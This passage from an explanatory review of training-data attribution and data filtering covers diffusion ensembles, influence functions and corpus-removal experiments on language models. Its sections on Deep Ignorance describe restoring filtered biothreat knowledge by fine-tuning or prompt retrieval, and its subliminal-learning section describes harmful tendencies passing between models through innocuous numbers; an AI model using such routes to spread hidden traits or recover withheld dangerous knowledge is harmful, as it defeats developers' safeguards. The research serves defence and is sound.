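Unused codes could separate the two effects. With 22 components and 50,000 units, more than 650,000 codes belong to no unit. Switching off the components in an unused code would shrink the ensemble by as much without removing any unit, because every unit would still have a component left. If an equal number of unused codes gave the same radius, the measured influence would be zero.

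The radius also fell for the retrained models, which have no ensemble to shrink, so the smaller ensemble cannot be the whole explanation. But that check compared 256 digits with 1,024, a small part of the range in the main study. Separately trained models can also differ by chance, which adds to their radius.

The retrained models showed only that the radius decreases with both methods, although Melcher writes that they confirmed that switching off components gives the same answer as retraining. An experiment in the 2024 paper comes closer to a direct comparison. Dai and Gifford trained a 16-component ensemble on 384 digits, and also retrained 384 ordinary models, each without one of the digits. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images with the largest effect and the eight that looked most similar. The two lists had an image in common for 272 pictures with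 switching off and for 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The two methods therefore agree with visual similarity about equally often, but this does not show that they pick out the same images.

Another test removed a whole class of images at a time, which reduced the number of generated pictures of that class by similar amounts under both methods. In one case, though, a model retrained without any pullovers seemed to generate more pullovers than before. Dai and Gifford blame their classifier, since shirts, dresses and pullovers look alike at 28 by 28 pixels.

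### Blur, compression and scale

Averaging can blur a picture. If one component would draw a face looking left and another would draw it looking right, the average shows neither clearly. Dai and Gifford compared their ensembles with ordinary diffusion models trained on the same images, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, where lower is better. In the 2024 paper, the ensemble scored 6.2 and the ordinary model 4.5 with 256 digits, while the ensemble scored 2.0 and the ordinary model 3.7 with 8,192 digits. The blur is worst where training sets are small, which is also where the radii are large. Some of the change in those pictures may come from blurring together a different mixture of faces.

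Like many image generators, Dai and Gifford's art ensembles compress images with an autoencoder, in this case the one from Stable Diffusion. They note that it was trained on a very large collection that may include the same pictures. If it does, removing a picture from the ensemble leaves its influence on the autoencoder in place, as with the shared autoencoder of Briq and colleagues. For one version of the CelebA ensembles, they trained a separate autoencoder on photographs that the ensembles never saw, but the 2024 paper lists no such version for the art.

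Commercial image generators train on up to about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest set in the study. The 2024 paper extends the fitted line to 100 million images and predicts a change too small to see. Nobody can check that prediction with the published ensembles, but the average could plausibly fall further.

A more serious gap is that the study has no test that names a painter in the prompt and then removes that painter's work, because all the text-prompted ensembles trained on photographs of celebrities. A model may have only a few pictures from which to learn a little-known painter's name, however large the rest of the collection is. Dai and Gifford's own account of the decay suggests that attribution should be possible here, because the relevant data is sparse.

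### Two images, either of which is enough

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because large collections are redundant. The features that matter to a picture occur in many training images, so the model doesn't depend on any single image. This would explain the results well, but it raises a problem for their conclusion.

Suppose a generator draws a certain picture if its training data contains image A or image B. Let v be 1 if it draws the picture and 0 otherwise.

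| Training data contains | v |
|---|---|
| Neither image | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Leave-one-out misses the joint effect, as it did with the "mat" documents in the counting model. It gives A and B an influence of 0 each, so the picture's counterfactual radius is 0, even though the picture depends entirely on the pair.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, treats the same case differently. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each the average of what it adds:

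share of A = average over all orders of [v(A and everything before it) − v(everything before it)].

Whichever of images A and B comes first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each image 1/2. With k interchangeable images, each gets 1/k, so the shares always add up to 1, while leave-one-out gives every image zero. Someone paying artists in proportion to their influence would pay out the whole sum using these shares and nothing using leave-one-out.

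In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai says that if a picture stays the same whichever single piece of data is missing, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any one of them. That follows from the definition of attribution that he and Gifford use, which they take from the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Philosophers have long known that such accounts struggle when two causes are each sufficient. If two people each pour a lethal dose into the same glass, neither dose was necessary, but most of us would still say that someone poisoned the drink.

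One reply to Dai is that a generated picture still depends on the training images jointly, which he and Gifford do not dispute. They point out that if the entire training set is treated as one unit, every picture is attributable to it. They also say that their findings do not rule out attribution to smaller groups, though these would have to be larger than one person's photographs or one artist's work. In the gender experiment by Briq and colleagues, the group was large enough, since generated faces changed clearly when every similar face was missing from the training set.

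So "unattributable" means that no single unit was necessary, not that the training images contributed nothing. Press accounts differ on this. Diario TI's *Los modelos de difusión pierden trazabilidad individual al ampliar sus datos* explains that generated pictures still depend on the training set as a whole, while the headline of Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* goes on to call such proof impossible.

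The Shapley value does not solve the problem of attribution in practice. If a million images are interchangeable, each gets a millionth of the credit, so none stands out. It also doesn't account for where the images came from. If B is a photograph of the painting A, each gets half the credit, although B would not exist without A.

A diffusion ensemble also cannot easily provide the group removals that the calculation needs. Removing one unit removes about half of the components, so removing two unrelated units leaves about a quarter of them, and removing four or five leaves hardly any of the 22. To test a group, the experimenter has to give it a single code before training. Dai and Gifford say they did not study removing several units together.

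If redundancy causes attribution decay, as conjectured, deleting duplicates from the training data should make pictures more attributable, because each remaining image has fewer substitutes. Dai and Gifford point this out, and their method could test it by comparing the radius before and after removing the duplicates.

### Copies with a small radius

Attribution decay describes an average, and individual pictures can be exceptions. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that even image generators trained on around a billion images sometimes produce near-identical copies of training images. Dai and Gifford give the rate as about one in a million. At that rate, a service that made ten million pictures a day would produce about ten copies a day, though the real number would depend heavily on what people asked for.

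Many of these copies, which Dai and Gifford present as possibly still attributable, might not be attributable by their own measure. Somepalli and colleagues found that the images Stable Diffusion copies tend to have many duplicates in its training data. If files are removed one at a time, removing one duplicate should change very little, so even a perfect copy could have a radius near zero.

This matters because Dai and Gifford also propose a way to produce pictures guaranteed to be unattributable. A company would generate pictures with an ensemble, calculate each one's radius and keep only those below a threshold. If each file is a unit, that filter could let through a faithful reproduction of a famous painting, because the collection holds so many photographs of it. Making each artist a unit would help only if the developer had found every reproduction and labelled it with the artist's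 name.

### Copyright and privacy

In a copyright dispute, someone who alleges copying normally has to show that the other side had access to the work. Dai and Gifford suggest that an unattributable picture "ostensibly" refutes access, provided that the developer collected enough data for the decay to occur. This argument is doubtful because a small radius shows that the generator did not need a particular copy of the work, but the developer still had that copy.

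In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai told Yavuz (2026) that the result was ironic: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." He also granted that the model would not exist without the artworks. Yavuz, an artist who writes a column on art and technology, adds that a company could still be liable for how it trained the model, whatever a court decided about the pictures it generates.

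Gifford told MIT that companies claiming their pictures are not derivative should use the new method to show it. Melcher objects that this would let companies use the scale of their collecting as a legal defense. He also argues that removing one file does not remove the work, which survives in other reproductions and descriptions. Yavuz and Dai discussed a similar case, in which someone removes all of David Hockney's paintings from the data. A generator might still be able to draw something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and glimpses of it elsewhere.

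James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that working attribution would let a court determine whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, but that the study gives reason to think attribution will fail for the models people care about. If it does, courts will need other ways to assess copying.

Melcher advises artists to stop relying on resemblance and to argue that generated images are destroying the market for their work. American judges were divided on that argument in 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* Judge Alsup rejected it, while in *Kadrey v. Meta* Judge Chhabria thought it would often be decisive but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made it. Melcher's advice on resemblance probably overstates what the false attribution rate shows. A court compares two pictures to decide whether one copies the other's content, but the rate measures only whether the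 generator needed that particular unit.

The result looks more encouraging for privacy. If removing all of someone's photographs leaves a generated face unchanged, the face reveals little that depended on that person's data. Dai and Gifford conclude that large training sets protect privacy to some extent. This resembles differential privacy, a formal standard that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Unlike a small average radius, however, differential privacy sets a limit for everyone, including the person with the most unusual face. The protection from a large training set also depends on other people's data staying in it, as in the onion effect.

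### Whether language models show the same decay

Dai and Gifford expect attribution decay in other kinds of model too, because redundancy is a property of the data. MIT calls it an open question whether the decay occurs in language models, which are at the centre of the best-known copyright cases. The deletion experiments by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this, since their models could still complete many texts after every exact copy had been removed. But the experiments did not vary the size of the training set, so they cannot show whether models depend less on single documents as the collection grows.

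A direct test would give each document a code, train the components on overlapping sets of documents, and average the components' next-token probabilities. Comparing these probabilities with and without each document would avoid the problem that one different word early in a generated text can change everything after it.

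## Withholding a kind of text from a language model

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) deleted every phrase they could find like "a beautiful five days" from 100 million tokens of text and trained language models on the rest. The phrase is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numbers normally come before adjectives. The models still scored the correct phrase above four scrambled or incomplete versions of it in 47% of tests. Models trained on the full text did so in 70%.

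Researchers remove a whole category of text from a model's training data to test what the model can infer from the rest. The category can be sentences with a particular grammatical construction, text on a subject such as hazardous biology, or everything written after a certain year.

### The design and its control

The experimenter defines a kind of text, writes a filter to find it, deletes the matches from the training data and trains a model from scratch on the rest. The experimenter then tests the model on new examples of that kind.

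Because a smaller training set could lower the score by itself, the comparison is with a control model that has lost the same amount of other text:

effect of the category = m(control model) − m(model without the category),

where m is the test score. Suppose the full model scores 80%, the control 77% and the model without the category 70%. The category then accounts for 7 of the 10 points lost, and the smaller training set for the other 3.

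Researchers have matched the amount of training text in several ways. Misra and Mahowald repeated some of the remaining text until every model had trained on the same number of tokens. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, cut all their training sets to the same number of sentences. The number of tokens still varied by up to 4.2%, because some of their filters removed mostly long sentences. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, matched the amounts most closely (this is William Dai of Yale, not the Dai of the diffusion ensembles). For each sentence they filtered out, they removed a random sentence of the same length, with similarly common words, from the control's training set.

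### Learning "a beautiful five days" without examples

Misra and Mahowald's models had 97 million parameters, and each result is an average over three training seeds. The filter searched for an article followed by an adjective, a number and a plural noun. Its first version found only 29 of the 49 examples in a sample the researchers had checked by hand. The final version found 17 of 18 in a new sample, and 2,448 in the whole collection, or about 0.02% of the utterances.

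The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. For each phrase C, the researchers calculated

score(C) = (1/|C|) × log [ p(C | the words before it) / u(C) ],

where |C| is the phrase's length, p is the model's probability and u is the probability from word frequencies alone. Dividing by u stops a phrase from scoring well merely because its words are common. The model passed an item if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days".

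The paper gives the pass rate by chance as 6.25%, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses. But the four comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the score of the same correct phrase. A model that scored all five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time. The 47% pass rate is still well above 20%, but by a smaller margin than the paper states.

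In another version of the training text, Misra and Mahowald rearranged the phrases into the pattern "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version passed 37% of the tests for the rearranged pattern, while models that had never seen the real pattern passed 47% of the tests for it. The models therefore did not accept just any unusual word order, and something in the rest of the text must support the real one.

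The filter may have missed a few examples, so the researchers also tested whether a few could explain the result. They added 300 scrambled phrases to the training text, since 300 was a generous estimate of how many real ones the filter had missed. If 300 examples were enough for the models to learn a pattern, their scores on the scrambled phrases should have improved, but the scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the missed examples don't explain the result, although the models may learn more from a real phrase than from a scrambled one because the real phrase fits better with other English phrases.

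### Removing the related phrases as well

The first removal showed that the models had learned from other text, but not which text. Misra and Mahowald therefore trained new models with a second kind of phrase removed as well, and compared them with the models trained without only phrases like "a beautiful five days". If the new models scored lower, the earlier models had been using the second kind of phrase as indirect evidence, meaning text that is informative about a construction without containing it.

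| What they also removed | Example | Instances removed | Further fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases with "the" or another determiner | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural | a few plums | 55,373 | large |
| The same, plus plural amounts treated as singular | six months is a long time | 62,744 | large |
| Text that made adjectives more common than numbers after "a" | a long walk | 571,874 | large |
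| Random text (the control) | | 571,874 | small |

The models relied on phrases like "a few plums", where "a" precedes a plural, and "six months is a long time", where a plural amount counts as one thing. The phrases that look most like "a beautiful five days" did not matter. Removing phrases that treat amounts as singular made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. The control lost about nine times as much text as the models without these phrases, but its score fell less, so the amount of text removed cannot explain the result.

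The effect of balancing adjectives and numbers after "a" is harder to interpret, because balancing also lowered the scores of a much simpler model that only counts runs of up to four words. Some of the effect may therefore come from word frequencies rather than grammar.

These second removals had much less effect when phrases like "a beautiful five days" remained in the training text, because the models could learn directly from them. An experimenter who removed only phrases like "a few plums" could have concluded that the models barely used them. Each kind of evidence hides the other's contribution, as the three "mat" documents did in the counting model, so the experimenter has to remove the direct examples first to see what the indirect ones contribute.

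### Fifteen constructions, two kinds of network

Patil and colleagues did the same with 15 constructions. They started with 83 million tokens of English Wikipedia, and each filter removed between about 0.1% and 18.5% of the text. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads text one word at a time. Both had 67 to 68 million parameters. They trained each network with five seeds on each of the 15 filtered training sets and on the unfiltered one, for a total of 160 models.

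The test used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "these books" and "these book". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), the doctoral thesis of Jaap Jumelet, one of the paper's authors, gives average scores of 68.8% for the transformers and 66.7% for the LSTMs on the constructions missing from their training text. These were 4.6 and 5.4 points lower, respectively, than the same networks scored after training on the full text.

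Some losses were much larger than the averages. When a phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", the LSTMs lost 23.2 points and the transformers 7.9. On sentences like "Only the boys had ever left", in which "only" permits "ever", the LSTMs lost 6.9 points and the transformers 29.3. The type of network, as well as the text, therefore affects what a model can infer without examples.

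Accuracy also misses part of the effect, as it would have with the image classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose a full model favours one correct sentence by a log-probability margin of 3 and another by 1, and filtering lowers both margins by 2. The model now gets only the second sentence wrong, even though filtering affected both equally. Jumelet found that filtering tended to bring the margins closer to zero.

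Some of the filters were also narrower than their names suggest. The passive filter removed passive sentences only if they used verbs from the test. The model could still learn the passive from sentences with other verbs, so a good score shows that it extended the construction to new verbs, not that it learned the passive without examples.

In one experiment, Jumelet trained LSTMs on text containing no words like "any" or "ever". English speakers say "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not "Mary ate any cookies". Such words normally appear in sentences where a general statement implies a more specific one. If Mary didn't eat cookies, for example, she didn't eat chocolate cookies. A simple classifier could still use the networks' internal values to tell sentences with this property from those without it, so the networks had learned the distinction without seeing the words that depend on it.

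### Finding the indirect evidence without guessing

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might matter before removing them. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate from a trained model's gradients how much each training sentence supports a particular behaviour. They used the same Wikipedia text, 15 constructions and kind of transformer as Patil and colleagues.

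For each construction, they ranked about 2.4 million training sentences by estimated influence. They set aside the sentences that matched the construction's filter, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest and retrained the model. The new model had the same starting weights and data order as the full model.

Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones for all 15 constructions and all five sets of starting weights. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points compared with the full model, while removing another construction's evidence lowered it by only 0.3.

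Many of the influential sentences shared part of the target construction's structure. One test concerned which noun "themselves" refers to when the subject contains a long relative clause. An influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a subject and "themselves" but no relative clause. The influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the random sentences, across the constructions where Dai and colleagues could measure this.

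For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing 60,000 indirect ones. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general, because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high influence, and other direct examples stayed in the training text.

The largest losses also call for some caution, because many were on constructions that the models had barely learned. On one kind of question, the full models scored 31%, worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues also did not check the 60,000 sentences by hand, so some may be direct examples that the filters missed. But their results for "only" support an earlier finding. The full models scored 82% on it, and removing its indirect evidence lowered their score by 42 points more than removing random text did. Patil and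 colleagues' transformers had also lost the most on this and a few other constructions, so the full models' high score was fragile.

### Reversing the evidence

Deleting a construction shows what a model does without evidence. An experimenter can also reverse the evidence and see whether the model follows it.

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, with sentences such as "I gave the dog a bone" and "I gave a bone to the dog". English speakers tend to put the shorter item first. A model with about 125 million parameters, trained on 88 million words, learned the same preference.

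When the researchers gave the model every such sentence in both orders, its preference for putting the shorter item first weakened but remained. When they swapped the order in every sentence, the preference largely disappeared. When they removed all sentences of this kind, it persisted. They then rearranged the rest of the training text so that longer phrases increasingly came before shorter ones, and the preference gradually faded. This showed that the model had learned it partly from English word order in general.

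Yao and colleagues read 4,000 sentences that their filter had kept and found one it should have removed. At that rate, about 2,250 such sentences would remain among some nine million. They added 2,250 sentences with the order reversed to keep the missed ones from favouring the usual preference. They call 2,250 a conservative upper bound, but finding one miss in 4,000 is also compatible with a rate more than four times as high. Checking more sentences would have made the claim safer with little extra work.

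These experiments bear on an old argument in linguistics. Children learn some rules of grammar even though they rarely hear the sentences that would settle them, so many linguists have concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested four of the classic cases in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They trained models on 10 to 100 million words, chosen to resemble what children hear and read, and varied whether the text included direct examples of the rules. The models scored above chance with as little as 10 million words, which weakens the argument for inborn grammar. But they improved more slowly than children as the amount of text grew, so the results don't explain how children learn so quickly.

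Nearly all of this work looks for text that helps a model accept a construction, but *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) examines what teaches a model to reject one. English speakers avoid "explain me this", perhaps because they keep hearing "explain this to me" where the first form would also fit, or because they have heard "explain" so often in other patterns. Removing each kind of evidence separately can distinguish the two explanations, whereas removing every sentence with "explain" could not.

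### Withholding a dangerous subject

A developer may withhold text about a subject so that nobody can get that information out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach with text related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered.

The researchers selected the documents to remove in two stages. They ran a quick search for terms from a list, then used a trained classifier to examine the documents that the search had flagged. Searching first saves computation because the slower classifier reads only a small part of the collection. The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that happen to use a listed term from being removed. In one version of the filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged.

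The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The second result partly substitutes for a matched control, because if the models had scored worse simply from having less training text, they should have done worse on other tasks too.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training. This resistance matters for models that anyone can download and modify.

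The filtered models could still use the information to answer questions if someone supplied a relevant passage in the prompt or a search tool found one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and reason about them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filters with other safeguards.

Filtering whole documents is wasteful, because a long and mostly harmless article may contain a single dangerous paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. The flagged tokens can be left out of the loss, so that the model never learns to predict them, or hidden from the model entirely. For the same reduction in the unwanted ability, filtering tokens did less harm to other abilities than filtering documents. It also became more effective as models grew, and it worked even when some tokens were mislabeled.

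The paper also identifies a weakness of any filter by subject. The classifier can only find tokens about the subject, while the filter should ideally remove the tokens that make a model more capable of something dangerous. The grammar results suggest that these two sets of tokens may be quite different. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, sentences containing the construction made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and usually far less. Nobody knows whether the same is true of biology, where a fact may be harder to infer from related text than a word order is.

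### Withholding everything after a date

Filtering by date requires neither a list of terms nor a classifier that can recognize the subject. It also has an advantage over other filters, since no text written before 1913 can paraphrase a discovery made in 1920.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces language models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and describes several similar projects. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small models, each trained on Wikipedia revisions and news from before a cut-off between 2011 and 2022. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The Ranke-4B models have four billion parameters and cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and were trained on 80 billion tokens of text. TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

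The recent cut-offs are mostly for testing forecasts. An economist who wants to know whether a language model could have predicted share prices in 2015 needs one trained only on text from before then, because later text may include what happened. Researchers could give the historical models harder problems, such as working out a scientific result published after their cut-off.

Withholding text written after a cut-off date works only if the dates are right, and later text leaks in easily. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which came from the scans. Another model, with a cut-off of 1930, showed knowledge of the president in 1936. Someone unaware of the leak could have mistaken that knowledge for a successful prediction.

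A second leak can come from the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Developers usually add this stage after the main training, and most collections of such examples are recent. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore counts a text as seen if it was in either stage:

seen(text) = max(seen in main training, seen in instruction training),

where each value is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researchers had a language model screen the conversations for anything that would have been unavailable before 2000. They also excluded subjects that existed earlier but only became important later, which is sensible, because the choice of subject can itself give away the future.

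The screening in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) can let through facts from after a model's cut-off date. It was meant to keep only "timeless" examples, without real events or dates, but the screening model's instructions define time-sensitive facts as those that could become outdated. One of the examples they classify as timeless is that React 18, a tool for building websites, introduced a feature called concurrent rendering. That fact will never become outdated, but it dates from 2022, so a model with an earlier cut-off should not know it.

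Even with a perfect filter, a fair control is hard to find for a model with a 1913 cut-off. Its training data lacks the last century's knowledge, but it is also smaller than a modern model's, with more scanning errors, older spelling and different subjects. If the model cannot solve a physics problem, any of these differences could be the reason. The series with yearly cut-offs offer a better comparison, because neighbouring models differ by only about a year of text. If answers improve suddenly in the year a result was published, the result was probably in the training data. If they improve gradually in the years before, that is better evidence that the models could infer it from earlier work.

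### Inference from scattered hints

A filter that examines documents one at a time can miss information that a model infers by combining many of them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues further trained two finished models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. When asked, the models could name the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

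No single document identifies the city as Paris. The first places it about 340 kilometres from London, which could be anywhere on a circle around London. The second places it about 880 kilometres from Berlin, which leaves two possible locations, and the third places it about 1,100 kilometres from Rome, which leaves only Paris. A filter that removes documents containing the word "Paris" would keep all three, and so would a careful human reader who judged them separately.

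The models also learned whether a coin was biased from training documents that each reported a single toss, and could describe a mathematical function after training only on individual pairs of inputs and outputs. They did this without the documents in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

This experiment did not test filtering, because it added hints to models that already knew a lot of geography. A model trained from scratch without any text about Paris might locate the city but probably could not name it. Still, the result is a reason to distrust reassuring tests on small models, since larger models may need fewer hints to recover what a filter removed. Token filtering, however, became more effective with model size in the range its developers tested. Both could be true if the missing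 knowledge is mostly separate facts that other text does not imply.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes even someone who read all of the documents together would find nothing to remove. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told one model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

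Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect. They served as a matched control, since the data were the same in kind and amount and differed only in whether the teacher had the preference. Cloud and colleagues also passed on harmful tendencies in this way, and found the effect with computer code and written reasoning too.

The trait passed on only when teacher and student started from the same model, or from very similar ones, so the numbers contain no hidden message that other kinds of model could learn from. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. If two networks start from the same weights and one changes slightly, training the other for one small step on the changed network's outputs moves it in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about.

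The danger is limited in most experiments that train a model from scratch, because the model's random starting weights match no other model's. It matters when a developer trains a new version of a model on text that an earlier version wrote. A filter based only on content cannot remove a trait that is not in the content, so the developer would need to record which model wrote each document and remove everything the earlier version wrote.

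### Missing facts and missing skills

A wrong answer from a filtered model can also mislead, because it does not always support the usual conclusion that the model could not infer the missing facts. A filter broad enough to catch every paraphrase and hint may also remove the subject's vocabulary, or practice in a kind of reasoning the question requires. For example, a model that has never read about medicine may fail to identify a disease because it does not know what "acute" means.

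Giving the model the relevant facts in the prompt helps to separate these explanations, as in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues:

| Answer without the facts | Answer with the facts in the prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model inferred the facts, or the filter missed them |
| Wrong | Right | The facts are missing but the skill remains |
| Wrong | Wrong | The skill or vocabulary is missing too, or the question is too hard |

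To check for the last case, the experimenter can give the control model the same prompt. If it also fails, the question was probably too hard for a model of that size.

Right answers are harder to explain, because the model may have inferred them from other text or learned them from documents the filter missed. Reading a sample of the remaining text helps, but a sample can miss rare documents. The experimenter can also add documents about an invented fact of the same kind and measure how many it takes for the model to learn it. If ten are enough, a filter that misses one in a million documents on the subject is inadequate for a collection with a hundred million of them, because about a hundred would remain.

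## Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

William Dai and colleagues had 2.4 million training sentences, too many to retrain a model without each one in turn. They used gradients to estimate each sentence's influence and retrained only to check the sentences they had ranked as most influential.

These methods calculate the effect of removing training data instead of training the counterfactual model. Influence functions use the gradients of a finished model, datamodels use the results of many models trained on random subsets of the data, and attribution by unlearning makes a small change to a finished model's weights. Each method scores every training example or group of examples by its estimated effect on one output, but only retraining can show whether the scores are right.

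### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much a trained model's loss on a test item, such as a sentence or a generated picture, would change if one example z had been missing from the training data.

The derivation starts from the average loss over the n training examples,

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where θ stands for all the model's weights. Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest possible J. At that point the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing z removes its gradient g_z, so the remaining gradients no longer cancel and the weights have to move until they do.

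How far the weights move depends on the curvature H, also called the Hessian. This is a table that gives, for every pair of weights, how fast the gradient entry for one changes as the other changes. Moving the weights by Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ, and the gradients cancel again when HΔ = g_z/n. The weights therefore move by

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g_z.

Multiplying this by the test item's own gradient gives

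change in test loss ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

A positive result means the loss would rise without z, so z was helping to lower it. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* by giving z an adjustable weight in the training loss and reducing that weight to zero.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how accurate the formula can be. Let the training data be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on each be half its squared distance from θ. The mean, 4, minimizes the average loss. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes θ by −6/4, or −1.5. The true change is −2, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is a quarter too small because the 10 is one of four numbers, and for one number among a thousand it would be a thousandth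 too small.

In a neural network, the table H is so large that researchers approximate it. For GPT2-small, which has 124 million weights, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries. One common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its table with the product of two smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million.

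### What influence functions measure in a neural network

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights, that training reaches it, and that removing z changes the weights little enough for a straight-line approximation. The first two assumptions fail for neural networks. Their loss is non-convex, so it can have many separate low points, and a model retrained without z may end up in a different one. Developers also often stop training before it reaches any low point, partly to avoid overfitting. In practice, researchers put the final weights of a single training run into the formula, although the derivation no longer guarantees an accurate estimate.

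The formula also ignores the order of training. Many models train on one collection and then on another, so their final weights may no longer be the best for the first. A method called unrolling avoids this by following the effect of a missing example through every later training step, but it has to store the weights at each step. Bae and colleagues instead divide training into a few segments and treat the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each. Their method, SOURCE, needed only six saved copies of the model and predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages.

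Samyadeep Basu and colleagues tested the original formula in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). Its estimates agreed fairly well with retraining for shallow networks but often poorly for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues offered an explanation in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022). Leave-one-out compares two separate training runs, but they found that the formula closely approximates the result of a different experiment. In that experiment, the finished model trains a little further without the example, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights and predictions.

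Mlodozeniec and colleagues later gave a more favourable account of influence functions, deriving them from unrolling without assuming a convex loss. In their account, influence functions describe how the distribution of trained models shifts when the training data changes. If they are right, a score can help predict the average effect of removal over many random seeds even when it fails to predict the difference between one model trained on all the data and one trained without the removed examples. Some apparent errors in earlier tests may then have been chance differences between training runs.

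### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel predicts a model's output from a list of the examples in its training set. Ilyas and colleagues trained image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recorded each one's margin on a chosen test image. They then fitted a linear formula,

predicted margin = w₀ + (sum of wᵢ over the training images i in the subset),

with a penalty that pushes most of the weights wᵢ to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on few training images. The predicted effect of removing any group is minus the sum of its weights. The same classifiers serve every test image, as they do for memorisation scores, and only the fitting has to be repeated.

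With 300,000 classifiers, each trained on half of the images, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of classifiers trained on new random subsets. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using the weights (0.4% of the data) was enough to make the classifier's answer wrong. Choosing 35 was enough when the images were mislabelled instead of removed.

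A datamodel does not estimate the leave-one-out effect, however. In the earlier example, the generator draws a certain picture if its training data contains image A or image B, and the leave-one-out effect of A is zero. With random half-sized subsets, the picture always appears when A is present and half of the time when A is absent, so the datamodel gives A a weight of 1/2. With subsets containing three quarters of the data, the weight is 1/4.

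TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to make similar predictions from far fewer models. It treats a trained network as a linear formula in its gradients, shrinks the gradients by random projection, and applies a version of the influence formula. It then averages the scores over several trained models, 20 in one comparison of image generators. D-TRAK, a variant for diffusion models, replaces the training loss with the squared size of the network's output. It usually works better, but nobody has a good explanation of why.

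### Making a model forget a picture it generated

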